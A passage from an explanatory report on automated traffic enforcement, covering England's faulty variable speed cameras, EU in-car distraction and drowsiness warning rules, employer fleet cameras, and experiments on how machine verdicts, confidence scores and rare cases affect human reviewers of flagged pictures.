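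National Highways identified about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, roughly one in 2,300 of the more than 6 million on the affected roads. Its statement doesn't include the number of drivers who received a penalty, which is lower because the police don't act on every activation.

Comparing the errors with 6 million activations makes the fault look smaller than it was for the people it affected, much as Amsterdam's 99.9% does. Most of those activations probably happened when the limit had been steady for some time, so the delay couldn't matter. A more useful figure would be the share of activations in the first ten seconds after a limit rose that were wrong. National Highways has not published that figure, but it could be very high.

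According to the government guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the cameras send their evidence to the police, who examine it and decide whether to prosecute. If the police checked only the photograph, the plate and the measured speed, they could not have caught the mistake, because all three were correct. They would have needed to know what the sign showed as the driver approached. At 60 mph a car travels about 270 metres in ten seconds, so a driver could easily read the new limit, speed up and reach the camera before it switched to that limit.

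National Highways went back through several years and counted the wrong activations, so records that could reveal the fault must have existed. The evidence package could include four lines from them: the limit on the last sign the driver passed, the time it changed, the limit the camera was using and the time of the photograph. Software could then reject any case where the two limits differ, and send any case close to a change to a person. A falling limit needs the same care, because the driver may have passed the sign just before it changed.

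The record should come from the sign itself, because a record of only the control centre's command will be wrong whenever the sign responds late. The sign and camera clocks also have to agree, since a camera clock that runs ten seconds slow could make a wrong activation look right. National Highways says it has developed a data check to prevent further wrong prosecutions and is working with the police to introduce it. It doesn't explain in its statement what the check compares.

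Drivers have to do less to get these penalties corrected than they do under the Dutch system. The police are to contact those affected, refund them and remove any points from their licences, without waiting for each person to object. But some drivers may have had a wrong penalty for years, and at the time it would have been very hard for them to prove what a sign had shown for a few seconds.

In June 2024 a driver sent Greater Manchester Police a freedom of information request about a camera on the M62 that had flashed at 23:04 on 31 May. The driver asked what each overhead sign had been displaying at that minute. The driver remembered an earlier 50 mph restriction, but also that the signs had gone back to the national speed limit by about 23:00, and thought the flash was a mistake until a notice arrived. The request alone can't establish whether this was one of the faulty activations. If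 the notice had included the sign's record, the driver would have known straight away whether to pay or dispute it.

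## Cameras inside the vehicle: reports to no one, or to an employer

The police needed a record of the seconds before the photograph to catch the fault on England's motorways. Such a record matters even more when a camera inside the vehicle flags a driver as distracted or drowsy, because the flag concerns behaviour over several seconds or minutes. The warning systems that the European Union requires in new cars alert only the driver, while the cameras that employers fit in vans and lorries send clips to a manager or a hired reviewer.

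### A warning that stays in the car

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have needed a distraction warning system, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* (Tuccille, 2026) describes infrared cameras on or around the steering column that follow the driver's head and eyes. EU law also requires a drowsiness warning, which can work without a camera by analysing how the driver steers.

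Article 6(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) allows both systems to record and keep only the data they need to work within a "closed-loop system". They must delete the data immediately after processing, and no third party may have access to it at any time. In a closed loop, the software uses the sensor's measurements to decide whether to warn the driver and sends them nowhere else, so the driver is the only reviewer.

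The same article lets national authorities obtain data from crash recorders for accident research. The recorders store the car's speed, braking and other readings from just before, during and after a collision, but must not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. Lawmakers could have allowed a similarly narrow release of driver-monitoring data, but did not.

The regulation's definitions don't include "third party". An employer who owns the van would probably count as one, since the system exists to warn the person driving. But the rule covers only the required warning systems, so it does not stop the employer from fitting a second camera. Data protection law still applies to that camera. Writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, Talus (2025) told a member of the European Parliament in *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment of In-Car Video*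 that organisations using in-car cameras must assess the risks and be open with the people they record.

The closed-loop rule was still in the regulation's text of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend other parts of vehicle law, but would change this regulation only by exempting some electric vans from speed limiters. In November 2026, three parliamentary committees backed a version that adds safety requirements, such as detecting children left in cars. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* mentions no change to the closed loop, and reports that the full Parliament was expected to vote in December. Similar warning systems may also spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on distraction warnings based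 on the EU's technical rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

Critics doubt that the data will stay in the car. IBTimes UK's *Every New EU Car Now Watches Your Every Move* objects that the law specifies no independent audit and no retention period. The objection about retention is only partly right, because the law requires data to be deleted immediately after processing. But it doesn't define when processing ends, and a system that looks for gradual changes in steering may need to keep measurements for many minutes.

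The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) contain the detailed rules on audits. Before a car model goes on sale, a testing body must make sure that its distraction warning meets all the technical requirements, including the closed loop. But the annexes' step-by-step tests check only whether the warning appears when it should.

A later software update could also let data leave the closed loop. Tuccille quotes a Forbes writer, Michael Harley, who warns that recording drivers would take only different software and a storage device. Using the required system to record drivers would break the law, but the car's owner might never notice. The annexes provide for inspectors to check the software's integrity during periodic vehicle tests, if the car's electronics allow it. A provisional deal from December 2026 would extend those tests to more driver-assistance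 systems. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* gives automatic braking and adaptive cruise control as examples, but doesn't mention driver monitoring.

### How the software decides that a driver is distracted

Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, distinguish the driver's state, such as drowsiness, from the indicators that suggest it, such as blink rate, and from the sensors that measure those indicators. A reviewer can look for a phone in the driver's hand in a picture, but distraction is a state that a camera can't record directly. To confirm that a driver was distracted, the reviewer has to check both the measurement and whether it justifies the conclusion.

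The EU's distraction warning system must measure how long the driver looks at the area more than 30 degrees below eye level, which includes the lap, the footwell and usually the central screen. By default, this area excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking there. A car at 50 km/h travels about 49 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared in advance.

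Researchers don't agree on what those limits should be. Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, found thresholds as strict as two seconds in the literature, while manufacturers were still struggling to make their systems reliable at longer ones. A three-second look at the central screen would count as distraction under the two-second threshold but would not require a warning in a new European car.

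The count also depends on how long a glance at the road the software ignores. The manufacturer chooses this setting, subject to a minimum of 50 milliseconds. Suppose a driver looks at the screen for two seconds, glances at the road for a fifth of a second, and looks at the screen for another two. If the software ignores the glance, it counts more than 3.5 seconds and sounds a warning. If the glance resets the count, the software counts two separate two-second looks and doesn't sound a warning. A reviewer who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether the software applied its rule correctly.

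A system can measure a driver's gaze accurately and still misjudge whether the driver is distracted. The European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, written by the research company TRL, lists good reasons for looking away from the road ahead, including checking a mirror or a blind spot. A driver who stares out of a side window may be talking to a passenger or waiting at a junction for a gap in the traffic. The turn signal and the vehicle's speed can help distinguish the two. Drivers can also see much of the road in their peripheral vision, particularly when they look sideways, so they may reasonably reject a warning even when the system measured their gaze correctly. The system can also miss distraction, because a driver who is lost in thought may be looking straight ahead.

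When the software can't detect the driver's eyes, as could happen with dark sunglasses, it may estimate the gaze from the position of the head. TRL calls this a rough estimate that can be wrong. A driver who lowers their head slightly but keeps their eyes on the road might appear to be looking down.

The official test reveals little about such cases. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, although manufacturers may choose to allow them. The driver stares at points such as a knee, the glove box or the central screen, and the system fails if it repeatedly gives no warning. The test does not count false warnings. The manufacturer must separately submit evidence from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers, but the rules set no maximum rate of false warnings. Laxton and colleagues explained that there was too little research to propose an official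 test covering a wide range of people.

The Belgian motoring publication Gocar.be tried the system in an Xpeng P7+. IBTimes UK reports that the system reacted when the driver glanced at the landscape or changed a song on the screen. The screen was probably inside the area that the software must monitor. The landscape normally wouldn't be, so the system may have misjudged the driver's gaze or applied an extra rule added by the manufacturer, as the EU allows.

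### Drowsiness is harder still

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) bases its drowsiness rules on a nine-point scale on which people rate their own sleepiness. The system must warn a driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. It detects signs such as fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and a car that wanders within its lane.

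To validate a system, the manufacturer has at least ten people drive until they become sleepy, usually rating their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The system can pass if its average sensitivity (the share of drowsy episodes it detects) is above 40%, or above 35% if the test takes place on an open road. A second way to pass uses a statistical lower limit of 20%. The Commission set these thresholds low because it considered the technology immature. A system that misses more than half of drowsy episodes can therefore go on sale, so an employer can't treat the absence of warnings as proof that a driver was alert.

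A warning may not prove much either. Suppose a driver is drowsy in 20 of 1,000 stretches of driving. A system with 40% sensitivity detects 8. If it also warns the driver in 1% of the other 980, it gives about 10 false warnings, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. The 1% is invented, but the regulation sets no upper limit on the rate of false warnings.

Manufacturers may use video instead of the drivers' own ratings, but at least three sleep experts must then judge it. The experts must not confer before they finish, must have passed a test of their rating skill, and must give a rating at least every five minutes. By comparison, one fleet manager looking at a picture of closed eyes has very little evidence, because the driver may have just blinked.

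Driving aids are another source of error. Halin and colleagues point out that nothing can be learned about a driver from the car's speed while adaptive cruise control is regulating it. Similarly, a sleepy driver's car may stay in its lane because the lane-keeping system is steering.

### When the clip goes to a manager

A fleet camera typically saves a short clip when its software detects a risky event, and adds a label such as "distracted" or "following too closely". In 2021, Amazon began installing such cameras in the vans of its American delivery contractors. The cameras, made by Netradyne, have four lenses, one facing the driver. Events that triggered a recording included tailgating, running a stop sign and distraction.

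In interviews that year with the journalist Lauren Kaori Gurley for Vice, several of these drivers said that the camera had recorded events against them for looking at a side mirror, or when another car cut in front of them. The events counted towards a weekly score that could affect bonuses and extra pay. One driver said that his employer had emailed Amazon for the images behind his events and received no answer. Amazon told Vice that accidents had fallen by nearly half since it installed the cameras. We can't tell from a handful of interviews how common the errors were, or from Amazon's own figure how much of the fall was due to the cameras. Amazon may have changed the process since.

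The complaint about the mirror describes the kind of mistake that TRL had described. A driver in a private car hears a needless beep and forgets about it, but in a delivery van the same mistake can cost the driver money, and the driver may have to convince someone who saw only the label or a few seconds of video that the system was wrong.

Unlike police checking a roadside phone-detection camera, a manager also knows the route, the length of the shift and the driver's record, and can ask the driver what happened. But the employer may have set the delivery targets that left the driver rushed or tired, and may save money by withholding a bonus. Someone outside the driver's chain of command would be a better judge of disputes.

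### What the reviewer needs to see

A still picture shows where the eyes were pointing at one instant. At 25 frames a second, a 3.5-second look down fills about 88 frames, and any one of them could have come from a quick glance at the speedometer. The reviewer needs an evidence package that covers a span of time to check the software's conclusion.

| What to include | What the reviewer can check |
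|---|---|
| Video of the driver and the road, from about 15 seconds before the flag to a few seconds after | Whether the driver looked away for long, and whether traffic gave them a reason |
| A graph of the measured quantity, such as gaze direction or eye closure, with the threshold marked | Whether the measurement crossed the limit, and by how much |
| Whether the software followed the eyes or estimated the gaze from the head | How far to trust the measured direction |
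| Sunglasses, hat, strong sunlight or a partly covered lens | Whether a known cause of error was present |
| Speed, turn signals, and any lane-keeping or cruise control in use | Whether the driver was preparing to turn, and whether the steering was the driver's own |
| For drowsiness, a much longer record, earlier warnings and hours at the wheel | Whether the driver's alertness was declining |

The suggested 15 seconds is for distraction and would be far too short for drowsiness. The driver should receive the same package before the employer decides anything about pay. In the side-mirror case, the driver could then point to the moment when the indicator came on and the van began to change lanes.

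This much evidence reduces privacy, because a longer clip captures more of what the driver does and says, and perhaps a passenger as well. Leaving out the sound would help, and gaze and eye closure can be checked without it.

### Should some monitoring report to nobody?

For an ordinary driver, there is a good case for a system that reports to no one. Its purpose is to make the driver look up or take a break, and a warning can do that without anyone else knowing. The driver also knows at once whether they were checking a mirror, which no reviewer can know for certain. And because a mistaken warning does almost no harm, software too unreliable to justify a penalty can still be useful.

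Data that leaves the car can also reach people the driver never expected to have it. IBTimes UK reports that Tesla employees shared footage from customers' cars among themselves, and that General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle allegations that it had not properly disclosed that it shared driving data with brokers, who produced risk scores for insurers. Neither case involved the EU's warning systems, but both show why keeping data in the car protects drivers better than promising to handle it carefully.

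The main argument against the closed loop is that a sleepy person is a poor judge of whether to keep driving. Drivers can also switch off the warnings, although they come back on when the car restarts. Tuccille cites a British survey of more than 1,500 drivers in which 54% had deactivated at least one of five driver-assistance systems. If a coach driver ignores six drowsiness warnings in an hour, the passengers have a strong interest in somebody else finding out. After a crash, a stored record could clear a driver accused of not paying attention.

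For professional drivers, a limited report could address much of this concern. After repeated drowsiness warnings, a device could alert a dispatcher, who would call the driver and arrange a break. The device would send no video, and the alert would not affect the driver's score. If the warnings were wrong, the company would lose perhaps twenty minutes, at no loss to the driver. The company would need a separate device for this, because the EU's required system probably could not share data about the driver with a third party. An employer should not deduct pay over a drowsiness flag unless the evidence comes close to what the three sleep experts would need.

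The closed loop also hides the system's mistakes. No one outside the vehicle receives the warnings, so regulators and buyers can't tell how many were false or whether people who wear glasses get more false warnings. Regulators don't need data from private cars to learn this. Manufacturers already have to give the approval authorities results from repeated tests with human drivers, along with the number and demographics of the participants. If they also had to publish the rate of false warnings, including a separate rate for drivers wearing glasses, buyers could compare cars while each driver's own data stayed inside the vehicle.

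## Experiments on showing the machine's verdict first

A reviewer who has all the right evidence can still judge it badly, because knowing that software flagged a picture may change what they see in it. Psychologists have studied this mostly with people who compare fingerprints or faces. None of the experiments in this section used pictures of drivers, so their error rates don't directly apply to traffic cameras, though some of the mechanisms probably do.

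### Fingerprints: the order of a list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database and give an examiner a ranked list of similar prints. The examiner then decides whether any of them matches. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the ranking affects that decision. The study was unusually realistic because the 23 qualified examiners made the comparisons as part of their normal work and did not know they were in an experiment.

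The researchers took 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality and prepared lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each. About half the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, and together they made 55,200.

Position in the candidate list alone had no clear effect on how often examiners missed a true match. The full report, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), gives miss rates of 26% at the top, 28% and 31% in between, and 26% at the bottom, and chance could explain the differences. But examiners spent longer on the top candidate, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top.

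False identifications, the error that could convict an innocent person, were rare. There were 49, or 12 after the researchers removed probable misclicks, and they clustered in the first two places on the list. Since the computer puts the most similar prints first, similarity alone could explain this. The researchers reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top although the true match was further down. This does not rule out similarity, because a close look-alike can fool an examiner wherever the true match is. Such choices also occurred only four times in the 20-candidate lists, and all four were among the probable misclicks. A follow-up with new prints provides stronger evidence, because the researchers shuffled some of the lists and false identifications still clustered near the top.

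A traffic reviewer usually judges one picture at a time, but if the screen sorts flags by score, the first ones may get more careful attention than the rest. Showing flags in random order would avoid this without any drawback. The finding about quick comparisons is more worrying, since traffic reviewers often decide in seconds.

Other forensic research has found similar effects. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines in which examiners' expectations influenced their judgement.

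### Faces labelled "same" or "different"

A flag is more like a label than a ranking. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. They analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who failed on two easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had made that decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

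| Label on the pair | Two people wrongly judged the same | One person correctly judged the same | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The label could have worked in two ways. Volunteers might have looked less carefully at the faces, or they might have looked just as carefully but accepted a weaker resemblance as proof. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two with a pair of formulas. If *H* is the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of non-matches that they wrongly accept, then

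sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion measures how much resemblance they require before they answer "same".

Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference that chance could explain. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well with either label, but needed less evidence to agree with a "same" label. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may therefore do little to reduce this bias. A fixed standard of proof, such as the Dutch rule on how many finger segments must be visible, should help more.

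Labels from a human and from a computer had the same effect, although 18% of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted a computer's. A Dutch officer who opens a picture that a colleague has already confirmed may therefore be as inclined to agree with the colleague as with the software.

Poor visibility seems to strengthen the label's influence. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, found that the label swayed people more when masks hid part of the faces. Glare on a windscreen could plausibly do the same. But people are bad at comparing strangers' faces, and even the volunteers who saw no labels got a quarter of the pairs wrong. A phone is much easier to recognise, so a flag probably changes very little when the picture is sharp. The risk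 is in pictures where the object is a dark, blurred rectangle.

Facts about the suspect can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 148 people a robber's face and three candidates, all presumably innocent. They randomly described one as a past offender, one as already in prison at the time of the robbery and one as a former coast guard member. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the past offender, 26% the prisoner and 23% the coast guard member. Most participants did badly on a memory check, so they may have been less careful than a real investigator. Still, the result is a reason to hide earlier parking charges from Dutch scan-car reviewers until they have judged the photographs.

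### When software picks the look-alikes

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on a task from their daily work. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. The participants had up to 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which face it was. The applicant's face was present in half of the trials.

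| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The researchers shuffled the faces and showed no ranking, so this experiment does not test the effect of showing a verdict. It shows how the software's choice of cases can make the reviewer's task harder. Software that searches a million photographs finds strangers who look remarkably like the applicant. A traffic camera similarly discards drivers with both hands on the wheel and passes on those holding wallets, or with a hand at the ear like Tim Hanssen's. A reviewer who would almost never mistake an ordinary driver for a phone user may still make mistakes on these. Tests of reviewers should therefore use drivers the camera has wrongly flagged instead of drivers chosen at random.

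Half the answers were wrong, but this is no guide to traffic reviewers' error rates, because the passport photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart on average and picking one face out of eight is harder than recognising a phone. The finding that long-serving officers were no more accurate than newer ones may carry over better. Practice helps little if nobody tells people when they were wrong, and a traffic reviewer may never hear that a driver had a fine overturned. Sending successful appeals back to the reviewers who approved the pictures would be an easy improvement.

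### Rare things are easy to miss

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a visual search task. When they reduced the share of pictures containing the target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

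For traffic reviewers, the consequences depend on whether real offences or false flags are rare. The company reviewers in Queensland reject about 19 of every 20 flags, so they rarely see a real offence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags are real. Using Wolfe's two miss rates, reviewers would wrongly reject 3 or 4 of the 50 if they missed as many as people who see a target half the time, and 15 if they missed as many as people who see one 1% of the time. These errors would let offenders go but would not punish innocent drivers.

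If nearly all flags are correct, the people checking them will rarely see a picture of an innocent driver. Matching faces to passports is closely similar, because nearly all travellers show their own passports. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only one pair in ten was.

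These rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of better camera software. Suppose a camera produces 500 true and 500 false flags a week, and reviewers wrongly confirm a quarter of the false ones, or 125. A new version produces the same 500 true flags but only 56 false ones, so that one flag in ten is false. If reviewers now confirm half of the false flags, 28 innocent drivers face a fine. Wrong confirmations have fallen by 78%, compared with 89% for false flags, because an innocent driver who is flagged is now twice as likely to be fined. Like the Dutch officer who stopped checking number plates, these reviewers rely more on the software as it improves.

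In another test, Mueller and colleagues showed 56 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which were mismatched. Each person judged a pair alone, saw a computer's answer, which was always correct, and then judged again. Within the first 40 pairs, people's initial answers had already shifted towards "match". A separate group of 111, who had no computer, leaned towards "match" about as strongly. People seem to adapt to the mix of cases they see, whether or not a machine gives them the answers. Hiding the machine's verdict would therefore not be enough to protect innocent drivers when they are rare.

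### Planted test images

An authority can test how attentive its reviewers are by slipping in pictures whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with baggage scans, using a system called Threat Image Projection. The system adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight away if they spot it (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. White and colleagues suggested planting known matches in face-recognition lists for the same reason.

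The right picture to plant depends on the queue.

| | Nearly all flags are false | Nearly all flags are true |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer rarely sees | A real offence | An innocent driver |
| The likely mistake | Rejecting a real offence | Confirming a false flag |
| What to plant | Staged phone use | Drivers holding wallets, or with an empty hand at the ear |

The test needs a fair number of pictures. A reviewer who correctly rejects all 100 planted pictures of innocent drivers could still have a true error rate as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. A reviewer who judges 1,000 pictures a day, 20 of them planted, would judge 300 planted pictures in 15 working days.

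Planting pictures with known answers may also improve reviewers' work, as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers to the 250 real ones, and told the students after each of the 50 whether they had been right, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T, and needed extra time for the 50 added displays. Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem less rare, and that it applied mostly to targets resembling the planted ones. Training on planted pictures of wallets may therefore not make a reviewer better at noticing empty hands.

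Planting many staged offences could also make reviewers too eager and lead to more fines for innocent drivers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise, but their target was a T, which is hard to confuse with anything else once a person looks straight at it, whereas a wallet can look like a phone. Planting innocent pictures is safer for the accused, because the mistake it risks is letting an offender go.

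Reviewers should know that some pictures are planted as tests, but not which ones. If every planted picture shows the same grey test car, they will soon recognise it. The system must also prevent planted pictures from leading to fines.

### Judge first, then look at the verdict

Forensic scientists have a method called linear sequential unmasking to counter the influence of labels. Stewart and Kukucka describe how it could work for face recognition. The reviewer judges the evidence without the computer's scores, records a decision, and only then sees the system's output. The reviewer may change the decision, but both versions stay on record. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer then checks the case.

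*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a fingerprint service whose examiners already finish analysing a crime-scene mark before they see the database print. This is meant to keep them from finding features in the mark merely because the clearer print has them. The service was also considering removing the computer's scores and shuffling the candidates.

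A traffic reviewer's screen could apply the same idea by showing the neutral question "What is in the driver's hand?" instead of "Is this a phone?" The answer choices could be "phone", "other object", "nothing" and "can't tell". The reviewer would answer before seeing the flag's category or the software's marks on the picture.

Recent experiments suggest that having people decide before they see the machine's verdict helps less than one might hope. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people in Germany judge 120 pairs of faces, some without help, some with an AI's answer visible from the start, and some with the answer visible only if it contradicted their own first decision. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them.

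The errors differed, however. When people saw the AI's answer from the start, they accepted wrong advice in 2.1% of all decisions. When they judged first, that fell to 0.9%. But in another 1.9% they had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so the system detected no disagreement and didn't prompt a second look. In total, people who judged first agreed with a wrong answer slightly more often than those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Hanssen's fine looks like a shared mistake of this kind.

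The design would cause another problem with traffic flags. If a queue contains only flagged pictures, the machine's verdict is always "offence", so it can differ from the reviewer's only when the reviewer has rejected the flag. The only change a second look could make would be to turn a rejection into an accusation. It would be fairer to let rejections stand and give confirmations a second look.

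Judging first also doesn't stop people from changing right answers to wrong ones. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People gave an answer, saw the decision of a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and answered again. The system helped most at 2 seconds. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from the first answer to the second at all three durations. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

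Results from other fields are more favourable. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers resisted bad advice better if they had first formed their own view. However, people may also cling to a first answer when the advice is right. People affected by a decision may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations no longer disliked diagnostic AI if the doctor had made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

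The strongest reason to record a reviewer's first judgement may be that it leaves evidence of any later change. If a reviewer answers "other object" and then switches to "phone" after seeing the machine's output, the system could send the picture to a colleague who has seen neither answer. The authority could also count such changes and compare them with the results of appeals.

The time added depends on the size of the queue. If the additional step takes three seconds, it adds about six hours of work a day for the roughly 7,400 pictures that Queensland's company reviewers judge, and less than 20 minutes for the 370 that reach the revenue office. The revenue office is the better place to start, because its queue is shorter and most of the flags in it are true. An officer at the roadside may have ten seconds in all, which leaves hardly any time for a separate step.

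### Mixing in unflagged pictures

Hiding the verdict achieves little if the reviewer can guess it, as when the queue contains only flagged pictures. Adding pictures that the software did not flag makes the verdict harder to guess, and also makes innocent drivers less rare in the queue.

In a late-stage queue of 1,000 flags, 900 might be true and 100 false. With the miss rates from Papesh and Goldinger, reviewers would confirm about 50 of the false ones. Adding 200 pictures of innocent drivers raises the innocent share from 10% to 25%, for 20% more work. Adding 800 instead raises it to half, for 80% more work. If reviewers then missed only a quarter of the innocent drivers, they would confirm 25 of the original 100 false flags instead of 50. This would spare 25 people a wrong fine per queue, but some authorities would find the extra work too expensive.

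Mixing is less useful in an early queue, where only 50 of 1,000 flags are true, because innocent drivers are already common and adding more would make real offences even rarer.

The added pictures also have to be hard to judge. If they show drivers with both hands on the wheel, reviewers will learn that every doubtful picture was flagged. Pictures that scored just below the software's threshold would be much better. Some would show real offences, so the authority would learn how many its software misses. But the Dutch and Queensland systems delete unflagged pictures, and keeping some would reduce drivers' privacy. Keeping only a close-up without the number plate, and deleting it the same day, would limit the intrusion. The authority would also have to decide beforehand whether such a picture could ever lead to a fine, and the simplest safeguard is a rule that it can't.

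If the software looks for both phone and seatbelt offences, the reviewer could check every flagged picture for both without knowing which one the software had flagged. A picture flagged for a missing belt would then serve as an unflagged picture for the phone check, so nobody would have to keep additional images. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged each picture for something.

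The second reviewer in a four-eyes check needs the same treatment. If the first Dutch officer also sent on some rejected pictures, the second could no longer assume that the first had accepted every picture. The police would then have to keep rejected pictures until the second check instead of deleting them at once.

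## Experiments on confidence scores and explanations

Once a reviewer has recorded a first judgement, the screen can show more of the software's output, such as a confidence score or an explanation of the flag. Designers hope this will help people tell correct flags from mistaken ones. Researchers have tested this mostly with tasks such as predicting incomes or judging product reviews, so the results are better evidence of how people treat a machine's advice than of how well they would read a photograph of a driver.

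### What a score of 0.9 should mean

If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 900 of 1,000 flags with a score of 0.9 should be real offences, and about 600 of 1,000 with a score of 0.6. To check this, an authority can group flags by score and count the real offences in each group. If only 700 of the 1,000 flags scored 0.9 and 500 of the 1,000 scored 0.6 are real, the scores are too high by 0.2 and 0.1. Researchers often average such gaps, weighted by the number of flags in each group, into one figure called the expected calibration error, which here is 0.15.

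Engineers can correct the scores with a conversion table, which might show the reviewer 0.7 when the model produces 0.9. But the correction works only in conditions like those of the test. In the Netherlands, rain led the police software to label some windscreen wipers as phones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flags with a corrected score of 0.9 are real on dry days. If rain adds 300 wipers with the same score, only 900 of the 1,300 flags are real, or 69%. A new windscreen coating could have a similar effect if its reflections resembled a phone. If the coating blurred the outlines of real phones, the scores might be too low.

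A change in the base rate can do more damage than the weather. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose engineers calibrated the model on pictures in which half the drivers held phones, so that the base-rate odds were 1 to 1. On a road where 1% of drivers are holding phones, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99. The odds for a picture with a score of 0.9 then fall to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. If only one driver in 1,200 is holding a phone, the probability is below 1%. The formula assumes that phones and harmless objects look the same on the road as in the test pictures.

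A raw score is therefore a poor guide to the probability of guilt. According to research cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), modern neural networks, a common type of image model, are also often badly calibrated, and many of their high-confidence answers are wrong.

Even a perfectly calibrated score estimates only whether the picture shows a phone in a hand, not whether the number plate was misread or an exception in the law applies. The system also computes the score from the same picture the reviewer sees, so the score is not a second piece of evidence when a shadow in that picture looks like a phone.

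A calibrated score can also be useless. About 5% of Queensland's flags pass the first human review, so a system that gave every flag a score of 0.05 would be roughly calibrated, but reviewers would learn nothing about any particular picture.

### People use the scores, but may not decide better

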